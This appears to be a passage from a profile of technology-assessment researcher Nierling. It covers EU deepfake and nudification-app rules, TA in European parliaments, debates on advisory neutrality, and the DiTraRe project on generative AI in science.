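Labelling has changed most clearly. The AI Act now requires suppliers of generative AI to mark its output as AI-made in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hidden mark could help a platform find the video of the journalist, but viewers may never notice the mark.

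The Act also requires users of AI to disclose deepfakes, a duty that has applied since August 2026. As adopted in 2024, however, it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It is debatable whether the exemption covers someone who posts a deepfake of a former partner.

The EU has not classed all deepfake technology as "high-risk", another of the study's options, but it has banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The 2021 study described a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that had done this to more than 100,000 women and worked only on female bodies. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes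 effect*, suppliers must have adequate safeguards against such images before they put a system on the market, so a general image generator without these safeguards could also be illegal.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but authorities will clearly have to enforce this one actively.

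They can also put pressure on the companies that lead users to the apps. The Digital Services Act, which was still a proposal when the study came out, requires platforms to let people report illegal content and challenge removals. It imposes no general duty to search for deepfakes, but the largest services have to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 2 December the European Commission used the Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. This approach is promising because app stores are often the main way people get the apps, and a few large companies are much easier to find than an anonymous developer.

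### What victims still lack

The new ban mainly targets the tools, and it is less clear what happens to the people who use them. TAB studied this question for the Bundestag in a project that began in 2022 and included a literature review and a commissioned legal opinion. Octavia Madeira and three colleagues made up the project team, which did not include Nierling or Jahnel. They presented their report to a Bundestag committee on 17 December 2025. German law had no explicit rules on deepfakes at the time, and TAB found gaps in the criminal law on sexual deepfakes of adults.

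The law was difficult to enforce even where it applied. Perpetrators often work from abroad, evidence is hard to collect, and victims reported that the authorities were reluctant to prosecute. New laws may soon close some of the legal gaps, although they will not by themselves make the police more willing to investigate. By May 2026 the German press was discussing a new law on deepfakes, and an EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes without consent where serious harm is likely.

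Jahnel has continued the work at ITAS with DEEP-PRISMA, a three-year project funded by the German research ministry that she has headed since February 2026. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement, *KIT Develops Strategies to Counter Internet Deepfakes*, quotes her and her colleague Dana Mahr but does not mention Nierling. Jahnel argues that many existing rules are too general to help much in prosecuting abuse. Her team will work with partners in law, ethics and innovation research to examine how well the AI Act and the Digital Services Act work in practice and to recommend improvements.

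The project focuses mainly on young people. The researchers plan to survey schoolchildren and young adults, invite some of them to discussions and develop an "action kit" with them. The kit could show pupils how to preserve evidence, where to find counselling and what the legal options are. It resembles the victim support that the 2021 study proposed, but would reach people through schools and youth work instead of a national office. The survey has to come first because, as Jahnel points out, little is known about whether victims go to court, look for psychological help or change what they do online.

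## Research on technology assessment itself and on AI in science

The studies of assistive technology and deepfakes were done for a parliament. In 2012, Nierling and Hennen began studying why many European parliaments have no institute that does such work for them.

### Seven countries without TA

The EU project PACITA, short for "Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment", tried to bring TA to places that did not have it. Its comparative study covered Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal and the Belgian region of Wallonia. In each, a local organisation worked with an established TA institute from elsewhere, and ITAS supported the teams in Lithuania and Portugal. *A Cross-European comparative analysis of barriers and opportunities for establishing Technology Assessment* (Hennen and Nierling, 2013) compares the reports of the seven teams, each of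 which held two workshops and conducted about ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people from government, industry, science, the media and civil society.

The teams wanted to start a debate about TA as well as collect information. This makes some of the encouraging results less reliable, because officials who have just attended a TA workshop may well be more polite about TA than usual. The Hungarian team also belonged to the Academy of Sciences, a possible home for a TA office. Hennen and Nierling acknowledge that the findings reflect the subjective views of selected people.

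In *A next wave of Technology Assessment?* (2015), Hennen and Nierling conclude that the seven countries could not simply repeat what other parliaments had done in the 1980s and 1990s. The countries that set up TA in those decades had strong research systems and a critical public that wanted a say in decisions about technology. Most of the seven were still building or rebuilding their research systems. In 2010, Bulgaria spent 0.6 percent of its economic output on research and development and Hungary 1.16 percent, against an EU average of 2 percent. Governments mainly wanted innovation and growth, which Hennen and Nierling call an "economy first" attitude.

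Hennen, Nierling and Mosoni-Fried (2016) describe further barriers in *Expanding the TA Landscape*. Small circles of experts made many of the decisions, and parliaments had little influence on research policy. Every new Hungarian government reorganised the country's advisory bodies at least once in its four-year term, so advisers could hardly build lasting relationships. Surveys showed less public interest in science than in the rest of Europe, except in Ireland and Belgium. Still, people argued about genetically modified crops, waste, a dam and an oil pipeline. Protests against shale gas in Ireland in 2012 made politicians there more interested in involving citizens.

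The best opening for TA was widespread frustration with opaque decisions. Many of the people interviewed wanted policy to rest on better knowledge, even if they had never heard of TA. The local teams proposed different ways to provide it:

- In Ireland, Portugal and Wallonia, some members of parliament were interested, so TA could serve the parliament.
- In Bulgaria and Lithuania, several existing institutions could share the work in a network and begin with a pilot project.
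- In the Czech Republic and Hungary, the academies of sciences were the likeliest hosts, but the teams doubted that they would find enough money, trained staff or political interest.

Hennen and colleagues are willing to adapt TA far beyond its original purpose, for instance to help governments plan their research systems. But they warn that TA could become an "empty signifier" if its supporters agree to every request for rational planning. An office that only helps a ministry pick promising industries is doing economic consulting. They therefore want TA to keep a "normative core", including some independence and a critical view of research policy. TA researchers disagree on what else belongs in it.

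### Whether advisers can be neutral

Parliamentary advisory offices serve opposing parties, and an office may lose its audience or its budget if one party sees it as an opponent. Nierling and Torgersen (2019), in *Normativität in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, illustrate the problem with the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, whose founding document of 1972 called for neutral assessments. The office at first tried to promote better policy for the common good, which others took as a preference for the Democrats. It then became so strictly neutral that its reports lost touch with reality and mattered less. A policy of balance, with something for every side, worked better, but Congress still closed the office in 1995.

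Yet even an office that recommends nothing makes value judgements. The deepfake study left the choice of policy to the European Parliament, but it had already counted a general loss of trust as a harm. Somebody who thinks that people trust videos too readily might see some benefit in that loss. Choosing criteria also involves value judgements. An assessment of a new battery could cover only the factory's emissions or also include the mine and the villages around it, and the battery will look better or worse depending on that choice.

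Nierling and Torgersen define a normative statement as one that evaluates something and asks others to share the evaluation. This request is especially awkward for TA because elected politicians are supposed to make the final judgement. Early parliamentary offices therefore stressed their neutrality and said little about their values. Nierling and Torgersen call this neutrality a myth. They think it did little damage while all parties took democracy and the separation of powers for granted, but that authoritarian tendencies in Western countries have made the question urgent.

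The dispute reached a critical point in Vienna in 2018, when the Belgian political scientist Pierre Delvenne urged TA to state its position openly, as Torgersen recalls in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *A neutral science despite fake news?* (2020). Nierling and Torgersen devoted a 2019 special topic in TATuP and a 2020 book on TA's "neutral normativity" to the debate. Their handbook chapter with Hennen followed in 2021.

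They want TA researchers to remain advisers rather than become campaigners. They ask researchers to judge facts by scientific criteria, involve people with different interests and world views, and negotiate the remaining value judgements, adjusting them where necessary. Several contributors to the special topic suggest how this could work. Kollek (2019), in *Implizite Wertbezüge in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, asks researchers to keep examining the values behind their own choices. Weydner-Volkmann (2019), in *Ethische Technikfolgenabschätzung als Kartografie situativer Wertungskonflikte*, proposes "moral maps" of the value conflicts in a particular situation.

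Nierling and Torgersen also interviewed Delvenne and Grunwald together for *Balancing engagement and neutrality in technology assessment* (Delvenne, Grunwald and colleagues, 2019). Both think TA has always been committed to democracy and Enlightenment values. For Grunwald, this means that TA must include different positions and may not favour a particular solution. Delvenne replies that values already enter at the level of facts, so TA has to commit itself openly to certain positions. Under Grunwald's rule, for example, researchers studying facial recognition in railway stations would set out the options, including a ban, and their consequences. On Delvenne's view, they should also say whether they consider such surveillance acceptable in a free society.

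In *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, Delvenne and Parotte (2018) argue that TA researchers should make their political identities explicit. They draw on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who regards open conflict between opponents as part of a healthy democracy. Schröder (2019) also draws on Mouffe, criticising TA's reliance on deliberation and calling for a more political and more plural TA.

Grunwald's rule is better for an office that serves a whole parliament, and the American experience supports it. It helps less when a governing party attacks the courts or the press, a situation close to the one that worried Nierling and Torgersen. Delvenne's position also has a practical weakness. Torgersen lists TA's values as sustainability, social balance, a fair distribution of risks and opportunities, and the priority of social problems over purely economic ones. A minister in one of the "economy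 first" countries could reasonably call this a political programme and look for another adviser. Torgersen himself says that the common good can mean different things in different places, and cites a chapter on the many conflicting values in Indian society from the 2020 book.

Nierling took part in this debate mostly as an editor and interviewer. In their introduction, she and Torgersen favour openness about values over a fixed list of them, and say that agreement on shared values has only just begun.

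### A lab with humanoid robots

Nierling also took part in "Robotic AI", a real-world lab that used humanoid robots to let people experience AI in a city. In a real-world lab, researchers and the public try something out together outside the laboratory. ITAS lists talks about "Robotic AI" from 2022 to 2024, including one for museums and one at an event on real-world labs as drivers of innovation.

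The title of a talk in Graz in May 2023 names the lab's main difficulty, a tension between "technological pathways" and "societal needs". For example, engineers who take a robot to a public library want to know whether it works there and how visitors treat it, but the visitors may think the library needs longer opening hours. Researchers who start with the robot can do little with that answer, however many people they invite. The assistive technology study avoided this problem because the team asked disabled people about their needs and about existing devices, and had no robot of its own to test.

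### DiTraRe and its grid

DiTraRe, which Nierling co-leads at ITAS with Scherz, studies how scientists' work is changing. The project has four research clusters, each with a test case from a particular science.

| Research cluster | Test case | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Protected Data Spaces | Sensitive data from sports science | Working out what a consent form for a study must contain |
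| Smart Data Acquisition | Chemotion, an electronic notebook for chemists | Making data transfer in the lab more reliable |
| AI-Based Knowledge Realms | AI in biomedical engineering | Checking whether synthetic data make it harder to identify patients |
| Publication Cultures | Very large climate datasets | Using language models to standardise the descriptions of datasets |

Four dimensions cut across the clusters: knowledge organisation, tools and processes, legal and ethical challenges, and "Reflection and Resonance", which deals with science and society. For the sports data, for example, one team plans a common vocabulary, another adapts the repository and a third reviews the licence agreement. ITAS is responsible for Reflection and Resonance and for the Publication Cultures cluster. It also experiments with new ways of publishing research data on OpenTA, an online portal for the TA community.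 One of its cases is TA's own digital methods.

*Interim report of the Leibniz Science Campus “Digital Transformation of Research” (DiTraRe)*, by Jacyszyn, Bach and colleagues, covers the project's first 16 and a half months. The project started late, in September 2023, had trouble filling posts and changed its spokesperson twice. It had produced ten papers by then, but four of them concerned computer models of the heart. The only publication listed under Nierling's name was a volume on digital methods in TA, which she edited with Leonie Seng and which was published in 2025. The ITAS team had reviewed the literature on generative AI in science and interviewed the scientists from the test cases about their data and the obstacles to sharing it.

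### Lab notebooks and trust in science

*The Impact of Digitalisation on Science* (Bach, Nierling and colleagues, November 2025) argues that digital research depends on habits as much as on software. It also gives the fullest account of Nierling's part in the project. She contributed the theoretical framework, the ethical reflection and the TA perspective, and wrote the original draft with Felix Bach of FIZ Karlsruhe.

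The paper's main example is Chemotion, an electronic lab notebook. Most chemists still record experiments by hand, and the paper illustrates this by showing a notebook from 1927 beside a recent one. With Chemotion, a chemist enters a reaction in a fixed format with standard terms, and laboratory instruments can send their measurements straight to the notebook. The chemist can then put the data in a public repository, where others can find them and repeat the experiment.

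This is a plausible case for electronic notebooks, but Bach and colleagues did not measure whether Chemotion reduces errors or makes results more trustworthy. FIZ Karlsruhe, where two of the four authors work, also offers a repository service for research data. The uses of AI in the paper are mostly plans. The team wants to try software that describes datasets automatically, spots missing or inconsistent values and suggests better reaction conditions.

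The discussion of trust separates the public's trust in science from integrity within science. For public trust, it relies on a survey in 68 countries by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, which measured trust in scientists by their competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Trust was generally high, but people rated scientists' openness lower than their integrity. In another study, most participants said they trusted research more if the materials, data and code were public. Open data therefore seem a good way to earn trust, although few people will ever open a dataset, and their reactions to a real one may differ from what they say in a survey.

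Generative AI adds to the difficulty because it can invent sources or data and obscure how a result came about. One remedy mentioned in the paper is to have several models check each other's answers. This could catch many errors, but models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

They also ask where human checking should stop, given the number of datasets. If AI wrote descriptions for 100,000 datasets and a chemist needed two minutes to check each description, checking them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Researchers would probably check a sample, and would then have to decide how many errors to accept. Bach and colleagues leave the question open. It has become more pressing since then, because AI systems can now do much more of a researcher's work.

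### Who sets the rules for generative AI

Science already has general rules on using AI. In 2023 the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, accepted generative AI on condition that researchers disclose their use of it and keep their results traceable. Bach and colleagues point out that AI changes faster than such guidelines. They ask whether researchers or higher authorities should take the lead, and how detailed a guideline can be and still be practical.

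Dähms and Nierling studied the rules of scientific publishers and presented their analysis in Graz in May 2025. An article with nearly the same title, which also covered research data, appeared in the German library journal *BIT online* in 2026. The addition makes sense because publishers' rules mainly govern manuscripts, while a dataset may go to a repository without any editor seeing it. An author could declare that AI had polished the text but leave out that it had also filled gaps in the data. Bach and colleagues suggest a separate guideline on generative AI for research data management, which could close this gap in the rules.

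Nierling's other work from 2026 consists largely of talks, for which ITAS lists subjects but no findings. In September, she and eight colleagues were on the programme in Regensburg with an analysis of how scientists discuss generative AI on the social network Bluesky. Such data can show which arguments circulate, but scientists who post there are not a representative sample of their profession and may not post about everything they do. Researchers' own use of AI may also contradict their views on which uses are acceptable. Anne Krüger and Ingmar Mundt of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin found such contradictions in the first results of a comparison of attitudes in four groups of disciplines, according to Dähms (2026) in *DiTraRe Symposium on Digitalization of Research*. Social scientists and humanities scholars were more critical than computer scientists, natural scientists and medical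 researchers.

A talk by Nierling, Dähms and Mahr, announced for Berlin in June 2026, was about "automated governance" in science and its effects on authority and responsibility. A simple example would be a research funder that uses AI to rank applications. If the software ranks a good proposal low, the applicant needs to know who made the decision and who can reverse it. A staff member who signs off hundreds of rankings a day is formally responsible for them despite having judged hardly any.

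TA has the same problem when its researchers use AI to advise a parliament. Steffen Albrecht, who works at ITAS and TAB, told the DiTraRe symposium in December 2025 that generative AI could help bring together different perspectives and check the quality of a text, but warned of cognitive biases and long-term consequences. Nierling wrote a 2026 book chapter with Dähms and Scherz on what digital change could mean for policy advice. Using AI also matters for the neutrality debate, because researchers who choose the literature for a report themselves can explain their choice when a politician complains of bias, but if they leave it to AI, they may not know why a study is missing.

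### AI risks and post-growth in one talk

Nierling's talk for Vigo in May 2026 was to connect these subjects with AI risks and post-growth. According to the Post-Growth Lab, the part on generative AI in science was to focus on technology assessment's own practices.

The phrase "societal AI risks" in her abstract may not include the risk that AI escapes human control. Her colleagues studied that risk without her, in a project led by Heil, so Nierling's own view can't be inferred from their work. ITAS lists a 2026 review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil of the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, and interview or survey material on experts' views that Ackerl and Heil released in September 2026.

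The talk's abstract does not explain how post-growth relates to science. One possible link is productivity. Bach and colleagues count greater efficiency among the benefits of generative AI, and a researcher who writes faster can publish more papers. A supporter of post-growth would ask whether science needs more papers, or whether researchers should spend the saved time checking existing ones.
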